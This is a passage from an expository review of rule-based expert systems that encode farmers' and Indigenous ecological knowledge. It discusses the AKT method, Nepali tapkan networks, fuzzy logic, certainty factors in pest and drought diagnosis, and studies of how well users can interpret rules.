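Conditions must be written separately so that a program can test whether they hold. For example, "Heavy rainfall causes soil erosion" becomes "rainfall causes soil erosion IF rainfall is heavy". Walker also tried asking informants how certain they were of each statement, on a scale from 0 to 5, but they were rarely comfortable giving a number, and Walker dropped the question. The knowledge base therefore doesn't show whether a farmer was sure of a statement or guessing.

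In Sri Lanka in 1992, Walker and a colleague, Alison Southern, tried collecting statements in a fixed form from the start, using templates such as "an increase in ___ causes a decrease in ___". Fitting statements to templates took up to ten times as long as writing them freely and often changed the informant's meaning. They went back to ordinary sentences and left the formal language for the next step.

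### One sentence in the formal grammar

A statement collected in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, shows what that step involves. It reads "Orange caterpillars can cause sickness in livestock". Taken literally, this could mean that the caterpillars bite. The interview record shows that the danger lies in feeding animals leaves with orange caterpillars on them. The word "can" is also a problem, because it leaves open when the sickness occurs. The researcher has to ask again, and Walker supposes for the example that the answer is "always". The statement then becomes:

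```
process(leaves, 'fed to', livestock)
   causes att_value(livestock, health, decrease)
   if att_value('orange caterpillars', location, 'on leaves')
```

Every formal statement consists of objects, processes, attributes and values, joined by a few fixed words such as "causes" and "if". In this statement, the process is feeding, which connects the objects leaves and livestock. The term `att_value` takes an object, one of its attributes and that attribute's value. In a causal statement, the value in the effect must be a change, here a decrease in health. The grammar also has forms for comparing two objects, linking them in other ways (cows eat grass) and negating statements.

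"Sickness" has become "a decrease in health". Walker points out that this sickness may have its own consequences and differ from other sicknesses in important ways. If so, the researcher needs a more exact term, and has to know enough to realise that one is needed.

In the later Windows version, described in *WinAKT Version 1.00 software description and user notes* (Randell and Sinclair, 1997), the user types the formal statement and the program checks that it obeys the grammar. The program then translates the statement back into stylised English so that the user can check its meaning. This catches many slips, but the English can mislead. Farmers said that the fodder of a tree called *dudhilla* does not fill the stomach rapidly. Walker encoded this as a low "ability to satisfy appetite", and the back-translation read "the ability to satisfy appetite of dudhilla is low", which loses the point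 about speed.

The 1994 program stored the researcher's plain sentence next to the formal one. In the Windows version, the English in the list of statements is the program's own translation of the formal statements. Anyone browsing that list therefore sees only what the formal grammar could express, unless the researcher has attached the original wording as a note.

### Terms and sources

The Indian knowledge base also had statements that green caterpillars and black caterpillars cause sickness. If orange, green and black caterpillars are the only kinds, one statement about caterpillars can replace all three. This requires a hierarchy in which each term is a type of the one above it, so that the program can apply whatever holds for caterpillars to orange caterpillars. Thapa used hierarchies and removed repeats to cut more than 2,000 statements to about 700.

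The choice of what goes into a hierarchy can override a community's own way of sorting things. Farmers in Nepal call a tree *malilo* if it is good for the crops around it and *rukho* if it competes with them. According to Sinclair and Joshi, farmers explain that malilo trees have deeper roots and drop litter that rots quickly and feeds the soil, while rukho trees have shallow, spreading roots and litter that rots slowly. Thapa put malilo and rukho in a hierarchy because farmers use them as classes. Walker recommended storing them as an attribute instead, a tree's "rukhoness", to match how the program stored crown shape and similar features. Walker accepted that the hierarchy was more faithful to the farmers but thought consistency mattered more, because inconsistent encoding would hamper the reasoning tools.

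Local terms need definitions as well as a place in the hierarchy. According to Sinclair and Joshi, farmers around Kandy in Sri Lanka call some plants "cooling" and others "heating", and tea growers in northern Thailand similarly describe soil as cool or hot. In Sri Lanka, the soil around a cooling plant such as banana stays moist, which helps neighbouring plants, and in Thailand cool soil is moist and fertile. Without definitions, an outsider might record these terms as temperatures. Walker found definitions hard to collect, partly because informants tended to define a species by pointing at one.

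Each statement also carries a tag for its source. For an interview, the tag gives the person and the date, with a link to details such as age and gender. Several people can be sources for the same statement. Researchers can use the tags to go back to the speaker, or to find everything women said about trees and crops. Walker also gives an ethical reason for the tags, which is that people who supply valuable information should get recognition for it.

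That recognition did not last. Many of Thapa's statements had tags for more than 120 interviews, which slowed the program down. Before merging Thapa's knowledge base with the one from India, Walker replaced the tags with a reference to Thapa's knowledge base as a whole. A printout of what the merged version holds on one fodder tree, *Bauhinia purpurea*, lists Thapa as the source of the Nepali statements and omits the farmers' names.

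### Checking, and going back to the farmers

Walker first imagined the steps as a sequence, from interviews to statements to formal encoding. In practice they became a daily cycle. Encoding the morning's statements showed what was vague or missing, and the researcher took questions about those gaps to the next interview. Thapa drew one farmer's account as a diagram and found several such questions, for instance whether more shade always brings more pests.

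The program lists every statement that contains a given term, which brings repeats and contradictions together. Some contradictions disappear when the researcher adds a condition to one of the statements. If a disagreement is real and neither side is clearly more reliable, both statements stay, with a note that they are alternative views. In an expert system such as MYCIN, by contrast, the rules have to lead to a recommendation.

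Walker and Sinclair (1998), in *Acquiring qualitative knowledge about complex agroecosystems. Part 2*, maintain that this cycle makes a knowledge base significantly more coherent, consistent and complete than less formal methods do. The caterpillar example makes this plausible, since only the attempt to encode the sentence revealed how little information it contained. But the coherence belongs to the record, and farmers' own views may not fit together. A researcher who keeps asking questions until they do may end up with a more consistent theory than anyone in the village holds.

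The last step is therefore to check the knowledge base with people outside the original group. Thapa gave a random sample of 100 farmers a questionnaire based on the finished knowledge base. Walker cites conflicting evidence on what such checks should find. One geographer's work suggested that basic farming knowledge is nearly uniform within a close-knit village, but a study in north-east Brazil found smallholders so different that each family had to be treated as unique.

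### The *tapkan* network

The erosive drip from tree canopies that Nepali farmers call *tapkan* is the best-known product of this work. One early statement was that growing *nebharo*, a fodder tree, on crop terraces reduces yields BECAUSE nebharo has large leaves AND large leaves have a strong tapkan effect. Walker preferred to split it into three parts:

- Nebharo has large leaves.
- An increase in leaf size causes an increase in the tapkan effect.
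- An increase in the tapkan effect causes a decrease in crop yield.

The conclusion about nebharo still follows, and so do conclusions about every other tree whose leaf size is recorded. These extra conclusions depend on a generalisation that the farmer did not quite make, and Walker notes that such a rewording may need checking with the person who made the original statement.

Sinclair and Joshi print the full network for Solma, a village in eastern Nepal. It has 14 nodes. Six are features of the tree, namely the size, texture and angle of its leaves, the density and width of its crown, and its height. Seven are intermediate steps such as the size, number and speed of the drops, and the last is splash erosion. Each arrow connects a change in one node with a change in another. In AKT's grammar, the link from leaves to drops would look roughly like this:

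```
att_value(part(tree, leaf), size, increase)
   causes att_value('tapkan drop', size, increase)
```

To follow a chain, the program looks for another statement whose cause is worded exactly the same as this one's result. If a second researcher had written "droplet volume" for the size of the drops, the chain would end there.

The version Walker tested could combine two causal statements only if the direction of change also matched. It could not infer that moisture stress makes stems thinner from the statements that moisture stress reduces a crop's vigour and that an increase in vigour makes stems thicker. Walker proposed treating causal links as reversible unless the user specifies otherwise. In the Solma network, the number 2 marks links that work in both directions. Some links work in only one direction because, for example, a tree can get older but not younger.

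The network combines what different farmers know. A typical farmer knows only part of it, and perhaps nobody knows all of it. It treats leaf angle and leaf size alike, although few of the 221 farmers surveyed mentioned leaf angle. The survey supports using one village's network over a wider area, because farmers at all four sites in the eastern hills shared the concept of tapkan. But what they knew often differed between sites, and people who depended more on a resource knew more about it. Knowledge differed little between men and women, or between richer and poorer households.

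Even a term as central as tapkan was hard to define. Sinclair and Joshi equate it with what hydrologists call canopy modification of rainfall. Seven years earlier, Walker had written that its precise meaning remained unclear, and could not say whether farmers used the word loosely or had an exact definition that interviewers had not yet learned.

Laboratory measurements have largely supported the farmers' terms for fodder. *Posilopan*, the nutritive value of a fodder, corresponded to the protein that reaches a cow's small intestine, once researchers allowed for tannins, plant compounds that make protein harder to break down. *Obhanopan* corresponded to how much of the dry matter an animal digests. So others can test a statement like "this tree is posilo", and it keeps its meaning when encoded as a formal attribute. But ranking fodder by digestibility would still mispredict what farmers feed,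 because when fodder is scarce they sometimes prefer the less digestible kind, which satisfies the animals' appetite and keeps them manageable. Researchers later combined the local and laboratory measures using fuzzy methods, which allow a condition to be partly true, and found the farmers' choices rational given their aims.

### What did not fit

Walker formalised 280 of the 306 statements (92 per cent) in the Indian knowledge base. In Thapa's Nepali knowledge base, 626 of the 698 statements (90 per cent) were formalised. About two-thirds of the Indian statements were routine to formalise. The rest took more thought, and some required extending the grammar or changing the statement's meaning.

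| What the farmers said | Why it was difficult | Walker's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Younger leaves are softer than older leaves | The grammar compares two different objects, not one object in two states | A decrease in age causes an increase in softness |
| Eating *karsu* leaves can make livestock sick | Only definite statements are possible | Eating karsu leaves increases the danger of sickness |
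| Caterpillars avoid leaves that cause sickness | A causal statement cannot serve as a condition | None in that version |
| Livestock get used to a fodder over a long time | The grammar cannot express duration | None |
| Manure and bedding, mixed together, make compost | The designers had excluded management | None in that version |

The first problem accounted for 38 of the 45 comparisons in the Indian knowledge base. Its solution is rather odd, because to preserve a comparison that any farmer can see, the formal statement gives leaves becoming younger as a cause, which cannot happen.

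The success rate of nine in ten makes the grammar look somewhat better than it is, because the designers had already decided to record ecological explanations and leave out statements about what to do. The count therefore left out much practical knowledge. This was a problem in the Kandy forest gardens, where another researcher was asking farmers how they choose mother trees for propagation. Much of what the farmers said was about which features were desirable and what to do about them, and Walker came to think that the grammar should be extended to cover it.

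The percentages also show only that statements could be put into the grammar, not that they kept their meaning. Walker saw no sign of unacceptable distortion but conceded that nobody had established whether the interpretations were legitimate. The approach assumes that ecological knowledge makes sense apart from the culture it comes from, which is disputed.

More problems arose when Walker merged the two knowledge bases. Both covered tree fodder in the Himalayas, but they shared only 14 terms, and their builders had encoded similar ideas in different ways. The merger was simple in principle, but the first attempt took several days. Only 29 of 128 species had a recorded growth rate, described with a mixture of "rapid", "high", "slow" and "low". No other statement depended on growth rate, so the program could look it up but not infer anything from it.

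Walker then tried to draw all the causal statements as a set of diagrams but could not find sensible places to divide them. The statements formed a single web of more than 500 links, while the software could display about 50 and Walker thought a reader could use at most 100. This limits how far people can inspect such a system, because a farmer or extension worker can check any one statement but no one can take in the whole.

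AKT nevertheless spread well beyond its first sites. World Agroforestry, an international research centre that adopted the method, lists projects on cocoa in Ghana and Cameroon, jungle rubber in Indonesia, rangeland in Lesotho and animal health care in Wales, along with Spanish and Thai versions of the software. The list is undated and its latest references are from 2004, so it is not evidence that AKT is still in use.

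### Keeping the story with the inference

In the summer of 1997, Alan Thomson of the Canadian Forest Service began a project with the Nicola Tribal Association in British Columbia. Members of the Coldwater, Upper Nicola, Lower Nicola, Nooaitch and Shackan First Nations bands took part. Thomson had built decision-support software for forest managers for years and knew that traditional knowledge mostly comes as anecdotes. The Dene Cultural Institute, working in the Northwest Territories, had reported that people often discuss several subjects in answer to one question, and that these are difficult to separate without taking them out of context.

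AKT separates them anyway, so that a program can recombine the pieces. Thomson's database instead records each interview question with the reason for asking it, what the researchers expected to learn, its connections to other questions, the range of answers people gave, and the inferences that can be drawn from those answers. It then links the inferences to resource management, including parts of British Columbia's Forest Practices Code.

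Thomson's design has an advantage over AKT because it records interpretations separately from the answers they are based on. When the Indian farmers' remark about caterpillars became a formal statement in AKT, the researcher's reading replaced the remark. In Thomson's design, a band member could accept an answer as recorded and still reject what somebody inferred from it, or object to the question. The disadvantage is that people have to draw each inference by hand, whereas AKT can derive new conclusions from different farmers' statements.

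The Bangor group also looked for knowledge general enough to serve a whole region, whereas Thomson was interested in representing how communities differ. He quoted a news report on how hard it was to apply one policy to First Nations with very different needs. He hoped to make the database the focus of a discussion about traditional knowledge in resource management, which would give the bands a chance to dispute the inferences before a forest manager relied on them.

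## Can rules handle vague terms and uncertain signs?

One heuristic in LOCUS advised removing trees when the canopy was heavy, but did not define how heavy. People who work with trees constantly use such words ("damp soil", "thick bark", "a poor site") and rarely need to define them for one another, but a program needs a definition. The simplest is a threshold, like Daume and Robertson's rule that two trees compete if their crowns overlap by more than a quarter. Under that rule, a neighbour with 26 per cent overlap is a candidate for felling and one with 24 per cent is not, although nobody could tell them apart from the ground.

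Engineers use fuzzy logic for vague words and certainty factors for uncertain diagnoses, though rule writers don't always distinguish the two problems. Someone can measure a soil's moisture exactly and still hesitate to call it damp, because the word has no exact cutoff. A forester who finds tunnels under the bark of a pine may hesitate because she doesn't know whether a particular beetle made them, even though that question has a definite answer.

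### Degrees in place of thresholds

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. A soil can belong to the fuzzy set of damp soils to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas in ordinary logic it either belongs or does not. A curve called a membership function gives the degree for each measured value. The curves for neighbouring words can overlap, so the same soil may be somewhat damp and somewhat dry.

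The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A fodder tree shades a rice terrace, and a program has to advise how many of its branches to cut. Shade and damp together encourage pests, so the developer writes two rules:

- Rule A: IF the crown is heavy AND the soil is damp, THEN cut 60 per cent of the branches.
- Rule B: IF the crown is light OR the soil is dry, THEN cut 10 per cent of the branches.

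The developer measures a crown by the share of the sky it blocks. A crown that blocks 40 per cent or less is heavy to degree 0, one that blocks 80 per cent or more is heavy to degree 1, and the degree rises in a straight line between them. The degree to which soil is damp rises from 0 at 20 per cent water by volume to 1 at 40 per cent. "Light" and "dry" are the opposites of "heavy" and "damp", so the degree of each is 1 minus the degree of its opposite.

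Suppose the crown blocks 70 per cent of the sky and the soil holds 32 per cent water. The crown is heavy to degree (70 − 40)/40 = 0.75, and the soil is damp to degree (32 − 20)/20 = 0.6. Developers usually take the minimum for AND, reasoning that a joint condition holds only as well as its weaker part, so rule A applies to degree 0.6. They usually take the maximum for OR. The crown is light to degree 0.25 and the soil is dry to degree 0.4, so rule B applies to degree 0.4.

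Both rules now apply, but their recommendations differ. The last step, defuzzification, combines them into a single figure. A simple method is to average the two recommendations, weighting each by the degree to which its rule applies: (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 40. The resulting recommendation is to cut 40 per cent of the branches.

With sharp thresholds, say at 60 per cent of the sky and 30 per cent water, the advice could only ever be 60 per cent or 10 per cent. For the same crown, the two methods compare as follows:

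| Water in the soil | Branches to cut, sharp thresholds | Branches to cut, graded terms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 29% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 31% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 36% | 60% | 47.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 47.5% |

Between 29 and 31 per cent water, the result jumps by 50 points under the sharp rules and moves by 5 under the graded rules. The last two rows show a side effect of taking the minimum. Once the soil's degree of dampness exceeds 0.75, the crown is the weaker condition, so extra water doesn't change the result. If the developer multiplied the two degrees, a common alternative, extra water would still change it. Interviews with farmers are unlikely to settle which method to use.

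Branches can be cut to varying degrees, but a tree is either felled or left standing, so a program that chooses trees still needs a cut-off. Two almost identical trees can end up on opposite sides of it. With graded terms, however, the program applies the cut-off only after weighing all the conditions together. Daume and Robertson's tree 2, which overlapped its neighbour by 1/5, failed on that condition alone. Graded terms might have let its low overlap count for less than its poor vigour.

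CLUPEX, which Mackinson describes in *Integrating Local and Scientific Knowledge*, is a working system of this sort for herring. Mackinson interviewed nine fishers, six First Nations people with experience of herring fishing, seven fishery managers and eight scientists, mostly in British Columbia. Several of the fishers said that herring scatter under a bright moon. Mackinson turned this into a rule: IF it is dusk or night AND the moon is full and bright, THEN the shoal is at mid-depth, its packing density is very low and it is very hard to catch.

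Packing density is a fuzzy variable. At 100 fish per cubic metre, it is "high" to degree 0.2 and "very high" to degree 0.4. Mackinson calls these figures degrees of confidence, although the density is known and only the choice of word is uncertain. CLUPEX reproduced the daily pattern known from surveys, in which herring school tightly by day and scatter nearer the surface at night. This is a weak test because Mackinson had drawn some of the rules from the same scientific literature.

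### Adding up uncertain evidence

A certainty factor is a number attached to a rule or an observation to show how strongly it supports a conclusion. In the scheme, which comes from MYCIN, two rules that support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b combine as a + b(1 − a). The second rule closes a fraction b of the gap between a and full certainty. For example, if one symptom points to a fungus with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5, together they give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order in which the rules are combined doesn't change the result, and partial evidence can never take the total past 1.

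The formula suits symptoms that occur independently. Sawdust on the bark and the holes it fell from are one piece of evidence, which the formula would count twice.

The Finnish Forest Research Institute used certainty factors in Pest Manager, a program to help forest managers identify which insect, other animal or fungus has damaged a Scots pine. Saarenmaa (1991) printed several of its rules in *Current Advances in the Use of Computers in Forest Research*. The program first uses the region, month, habitat, tree height and damaged part to narrow the list of possible causes. For instance, pine shoot beetles stay on the list if the crown is damaged and the tree is at least 1 metre tall, or if the trunk or branches are damaged and it is at least 3 metres tall.

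The program then asks about symptoms. A partly dead upper crown gives the beetles a factor of only 25 per cent, because many things can cause it. Hollow shoots that are not full of sawdust give 100 per cent. To identify the species, the user looks at drawings of the tunnels different beetles make under the bark and picks the closest match, entering a lower certainty if unsure. The tunnels of the common pine shoot beetle give 80 per cent, since some other species make similar ones. If the bark is also thick and the main tunnel pitchy, the factor rises to 100 per cent. In MYCIN's scheme, a user who is 70 per cent sure of the drawing would get a factor of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

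The developers set these factors through their own deliberation and experts' opinions. Pest Manager converts the totals back into words, with "suggestive evidence" below 80 per cent and "strongly suggestive evidence" above it, so the output again has a sharp cutoff. The user still has to interpret vague words, such as by deciding whether the bark counts as thick.

Experts tried the system on 63 cases, when it had about 250 rules for 48 damaging agents. *A rule-based expert system for the diagnosis of biotic damage* (Vaekevae and Saaremaa, 1992) reports that its diagnosis was "reasonably correct" in 81 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to nearly 90 per cent. That is a respectable score, although "reasonably correct" is a vague term, and experts may notice symptoms that a forest manager would miss. The overall score also doesn't show whether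 the certainty factors are right. To check the 80 per cent certainty factor for tunnels, someone would have to collect many pines with such tunnels and see whether the beetle had made them in about four cases out of five.

Saarenmaa concedes that human experts "do not think exactly with rules". They look at the tree, compare it with others they have seen, and turn to general theory if the problem is new. Saarenmaa thinks that one or two photographs could replace a number of rules, and that the whole process by which a tree dies is too complicated for a rule-based system to diagnose.

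### Signs of drought in KwaZulu-Natal

Akanbi and Masinde (2018), in *Towards the Development of a Rule-based Drought Early Warning Expert Systems*, applied MYCIN's arithmetic to Indigenous signs. They worked with 21 local experts in Swayimane, a farming area in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The experts gave interviews and answered a 32-question questionnaire on weather, sky, plants and animals. Groups of 6 to 10 also met through a local intermediary. A phone app recorded pictures of the signs, with descriptions and locations.

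The resulting knowledge base covers about 32 signs. One rule is IF the *phezukomkhono* bird is sighted AND the guava tree is flowering AND the *wiki-jolo* tree is blooming AND the *umphenjane* tree is flowering, THEN there is no evidence of drought and spring is beginning (0.85). The 0.85 is the experts' confidence in the rule. Akanbi and Masinde do not explain how they got one number from the views of 21 people. This gap matters because Walker's informants were so reluctant to put a number on their certainty.

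The user adds a certainty for each observation. In Akanbi and Masinde's worked example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 requires umphenjane in bloom (which the user gives 0.9), moist soil (0.5), the bird (0.8) and humid air (0.7). The program multiplies the lowest of these, 0.5, by 0.8, which gives "no evidence of drought" a certainty of 0.4. If another rule has already given this conclusion a certainty of 0.9, the total becomes 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) × 0.4 = 0.94.

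The 0.5 for the soil could mean that the user examined the soil closely and found it middling, or that the user only glanced at it. The first case is vagueness and the second is uncertainty, but the program treats them alike.

The program may also count the same signs twice. The knowledge base has a separate rule for each of the four signs, with factors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Given the same user's answers, these rules yield 0.36, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.42, which combine to about 0.86. If the program then combines this with the 0.4 from the joint rule, the result rises to 0.91, although the user has seen nothing new.

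Some of the rules describe a drought more than they forecast one. The rule that concludes "evidence of drought" requires thin animals, wilting plants, no rain, high temperatures and a clear sky, among other things. A farmer who sees all these signs has little need for the program. Flowering times and the arrival of birds might give earlier warning, but Akanbi and Masinde compared no forecasts with later rainfall and left verification and validation to future work. They nevertheless call the system an effective tool for improving drought forecasts. To support that claim, they would need to record its forecasts before several seasons and show that these were more accurate than a simple guess based on the average year. The 94 per cent in the worked case is not evidence of accuracy, because it comes entirely from numbers that people typed in.

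### Do people think in fuzzy logic?

In 2009 Fikret Berkes and Mina Kislalioglu Berkes argued that Indigenous knowledge deals with complex ecosystems through simple prescriptions that resemble fuzzy logic. In their account, scientists tend to measure a few variables exactly, whereas Indigenous people watch many variables and judge each one roughly. Their examples include Inuit observations of contamination in Arctic animals. Fikret Berkes has interpreted the knowledge of fishers in Grenada in the same way.

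Cobb, Berkes and Berkes, in *Ecosystem-Based Management & Marine Environmental Quality in Northern Canada*, describe how a toxicologist can detect a fish's exposure to heavy metals by measuring a single protein, metallothionein, in its tissues. Heavy metals raise metallothionein levels 20 to 50 times, while certain hormones raise them only 2 to 4 times. A hunter has no such test and has to judge contamination from the look and behaviour of the whole animal.

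The Grenadian fishers also rely on several signs. Grant (2006), in *Managing small-scale fisheries in the Caribbean*, interviewed 40 of them in the town of Gouyave, who had an average of 21 years' experience. Nearly all took seabirds as a sign of fish. Noddies meant sailfish, while boobies, frigatebirds and laughing gulls meant dolphinfish and yellowfin tuna. The fishers also watched the current and the colour of the water, which they classed as blue, green or dark green. They largely agreed that the colour varied, but agreed less about which fish went with which colour.

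All this supports the claim that people judge many signs roughly. It gives much less support to the comparison with fuzzy logic, which is a particular set of operations. A fisher who sees frigatebirds over unpromising water might go by the weaker sign, as the minimum operation in fuzzy logic does. But the fisher might also count the signs for and against, trust the birds and ignore the water, or remember a similar morning. Even a detailed list of the signs fishers use cannot show which method they follow, so a researcher would have to present them with different combinations of signs and see whether one bad sign overrides a good one.

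The CLUPEX case counts somewhat against the comparison. Mackinson asked interviewees to rank the factors that shaped the herring shoals, but many found this almost impossible. Mackinson dropped the ranking and weighted the rules by the evidence for them. The weights therefore came from the modeller, although the fishers had supplied the observations.

The arithmetic is also hard to accept as an account of what people mean. A soil that is "damp" to degree 0.5 is also "not damp" to degree 0.5. If "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, "this soil is damp and not damp" is exactly as true as "this soil is damp". Fuzzy logic is better regarded as a convenient notation that lets an engineer keep the farmer's word in the rule and calculate with it, which is useful whether or not the farmer thinks that way.

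Berkes and Berkes's contrast also depends on a familiar division between holistic traditional knowledge and a science that takes things apart. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018), in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, argue that this division misdescribes both. They adopt a broad definition of a mechanism, as things and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, and find one in Bali's rice terraces. Groups of farmers called subaks share water, and temples coordinate when each group irrigates its fields and leaves them fallow. Leaving neighbouring fields fallow at the same time stops pests from spreading, but if everyone plants at once there isn't enough water.

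The anthropologist Stephen Lansing simulated 172 subaks along two rivers. A single schedule for all of them caused the worst water shortage, and 172 separate schedules caused the worst pest damage. The 14 schedules that the temples actually used best balanced the two problems. Government engineers had replaced this system with continuous planting in the 1970s, and pest outbreaks and water shortages followed.

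Ludwig and Poliseli conclude that holders of traditional knowledge can identify mechanisms as well as manage them. But they admit that Lansing wrote little about how the Balinese themselves explained their system, so the Balinese case is better evidence of management than of explanation. The Nepali farmers' account of tapkan, which AKT stored as a causal network, supports the conclusion more directly because the farmers stated the causal steps themselves.

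Other traditional rules contain no mechanism. Ludwig and Poliseli point out that the herring rule about moonlight works without explaining why the fish scatter, and would work equally well for someone who believed that the moon acted on purpose. The Chisasibi Cree of northern Quebec have a third kind of rule, under which caribou hunts will go well in coming years only if hunters respect the caribou, kill no more than they need and do not let carcasses rot. An engineer could draw a membership curve for "more than they need", but it would not represent the Cree understanding that the animals control the hunt.

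A rule writer can turn a pattern such as the moonlight rule into a fuzzy rule with little change. An explanation also needs its causal links, which grading the vague terms does not supply.

### Whose "damp"?

In the fodder tree example, the developer decided that soil begins to be damp at 20 per cent water and is fully damp at 40. If farmers in the next valley put these points at 30 and 50, the same soil, with 32 per cent water, would be damp only to degree 0.1, and the advice would drop from cutting 40 per cent of the branches to cutting 15 per cent. Graded terms keep the advice from jumping when the soil is slightly wetter, but the advice still depends heavily on where someone sets these points.

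The two groups of farmers may disagree only about the word, and both may have good reason for their usage. Sand that holds 32 per cent water is very wet, while a heavy clay with the same amount may feel only moist. A word can also cover more than one measurement. The Thai tea growers' "cool" soil is fertile as well as moist, so a curve based on moisture would capture only half of the word's meaning.

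A developer could set the curve by taking people round plots of known moisture and recording how many call each one damp. If 12 out of 20 do, the degree is 0.6. This ties the curve to local speech, but the degree then measures agreement between speakers, so a plot on which people confidently disagree would get the same degree as one that everybody finds borderline. The developer could instead adjust the curves until the program's advice matched past decisions, but the curves would then also fit errors in the data, like Daume and Robertson's thresholds.

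Either method takes a lot of work, and the work grows quickly as conditions are added. Four conditions with three grades each can combine in 81 ways, and the rules have to cover every combination that matters.

Akanbi and Masinde suggest extending their system by collecting knowledge in other areas. If they simply added the new rules to the old ones, "soil moisture is high" could have several meanings. They could avoid this by labelling each rule with where it came from and keeping a separate curve for each place. Someone would still have to decide which curve applies to a farm between two valleys, and would have some power over the advice the farmer receives.

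## Are rules easier for field users to understand, check and use?

A farmer can object to someone else's definition of damp soil only if she can see that the program used it. Advocates of rule systems consider this kind of checking the main advantage of rules over models fitted to data. They claim that the system can list the rules and facts behind its advice, that a forester can identify the rule she disagrees with, and that a developer can change that rule without refitting everything else.

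An invented program that advises when heavy machines may enter a stand illustrates the claim. It has two rules:

- Rule 1: IF the soil is clay AND more than 30 mm of rain fell in the past week, THEN the ground is soft.
- Rule 2: IF the ground is soft, THEN keep machines out.

One January, the program advises keeping machines out of a stand on clay. The forester asks why and gets a trace showing that the clay and 42 mm of rain satisfied rule 1, which concluded that the ground was soft, and that this conclusion satisfied rule 2. She agrees with rule 2, but the ground has since frozen hard enough to carry a harvester, so the conclusion from rule 1 is false. The developer adds the condition "AND the ground is not frozen" to rule 1, and the program now allows the machines in.

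If the program were a model fitted to harvesting records, the developer would have to find records from frozen ground, add them and refit the model. Refitting might also change the advice for stands where the ground never freezes.

The forester in this example reads a rule, predicts what it will do, notices a mistake and makes a better decision. These are separate abilities, and people who manage one often fail at another.

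### Reading a rule

The tests closest to forestry involve German dairy farmers. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (Girmay and Möhrle, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that warns of mastitis, an udder infection. The program could explain a warning in plain text, as rules that check whether each of a cow's measurements is in the healthy range, as a comparison with the herd, or as a chart of the cow's measurements over time. In an earlier survey, 14 farmers rated each format from 1 to 5. Girmay and Möhrle then asked 13 employees of software providers how they thought farmers would respond. The table gives the median ratings.

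| Format | Easy to understand: farmers | Easy to understand: providers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: providers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rules | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Herd comparison | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Chart over time | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The farmers found the rules easiest to understand but preferred the chart. Most of them said changes in the individual animal matter most for a decision. Six of the 13 software people expected farmers to prefer the rules, perhaps because people who work with code tend to think in rules. The groups were very small, and the farmers reported how well they understood each format but weren't tested on it. The survey also didn't show why they trusted the chart least even though they preferred it.

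Still, the preference for charts makes sense, because some cows always have slightly high readings and a fixed threshold would flag them every day. A forester likewise worries more about a crown that thinned last summer than one that has been thin for twenty years.

Farmers also differ in how much explanation they want. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, surveyed 40 dairy farmers, interviewed eight of them and sorted the answers into five groups. One group, 17.5 per cent of the sample, wanted brief explanations and mostly relied on their own experience. Another, 25 per cent, wanted explanations where they felt unsure, such as in breeding, but none about feeding, which they felt they knew thoroughly. This weakens the idea that users will correct the rules, because the farmers best able to spot a bad feeding rule may be the least inclined to read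 it.

### Predicting what the rules will do

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can use rules they have never seen. They recruited 900 people online and gave them small sets of rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter it.

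Each extra line of rules added about one second to response times, and each extra concept defined within the rules added about six seconds. "What if" questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple prediction, and people usually got more of them wrong. The number of rules, up to ten, had no clear effect on accuracy.

The accuracy result overstates how accurately people use the rules, because Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions, although many of them probably failed because they were rushing to get paid. Most participants were also North Americans with time to study a screen.

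New concepts make rules slower to use, which matters for systems that reason in chains. "The ground is soft" is one such concept, and so is each intermediate step in the tapkan network. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules named the conditions and referred back to the name. But those names were new to everyone. A Nepali farmer already knows what tapkan means, so a rule that uses the word may take her no extra time, while an outsider has to learn it. This is a practical reason to keep local terms in the rules.

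Whenever a forester proposes a correction, she has to answer a "what if" question about what else will change. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested explanations of recommendations made to groups, also found such questions hard. They took participants nearly two minutes each, compared with about 50 seconds to predict a recommendation and under 40 to judge whether one was correct. Text or graph explanations barely changed these times.

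People can predict the output of a small, readable model much more easily than that of a neural network. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people worked through models by hand, and they took longer as the number of operations rose. Neural networks took noticeably longer than decision trees, sometimes over half an hour for a single answer.

### Noticing mistakes and deciding better

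Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of a flat, and only some people saw its formula, but everyone was shown the same predictions.

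In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But for ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They could have made better estimates by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

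The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so it badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the formula distracted people from what was unusual about a flat. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the formula did not appear. In the fourth, the researchers warned a randomly chosen group when a flat was unusual, and the harm essentially disappeared for that group. The evidence for warnings is stronger than the evidence for asking people for their own estimates first, because the third experiment differed from the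 earlier ones in several ways.

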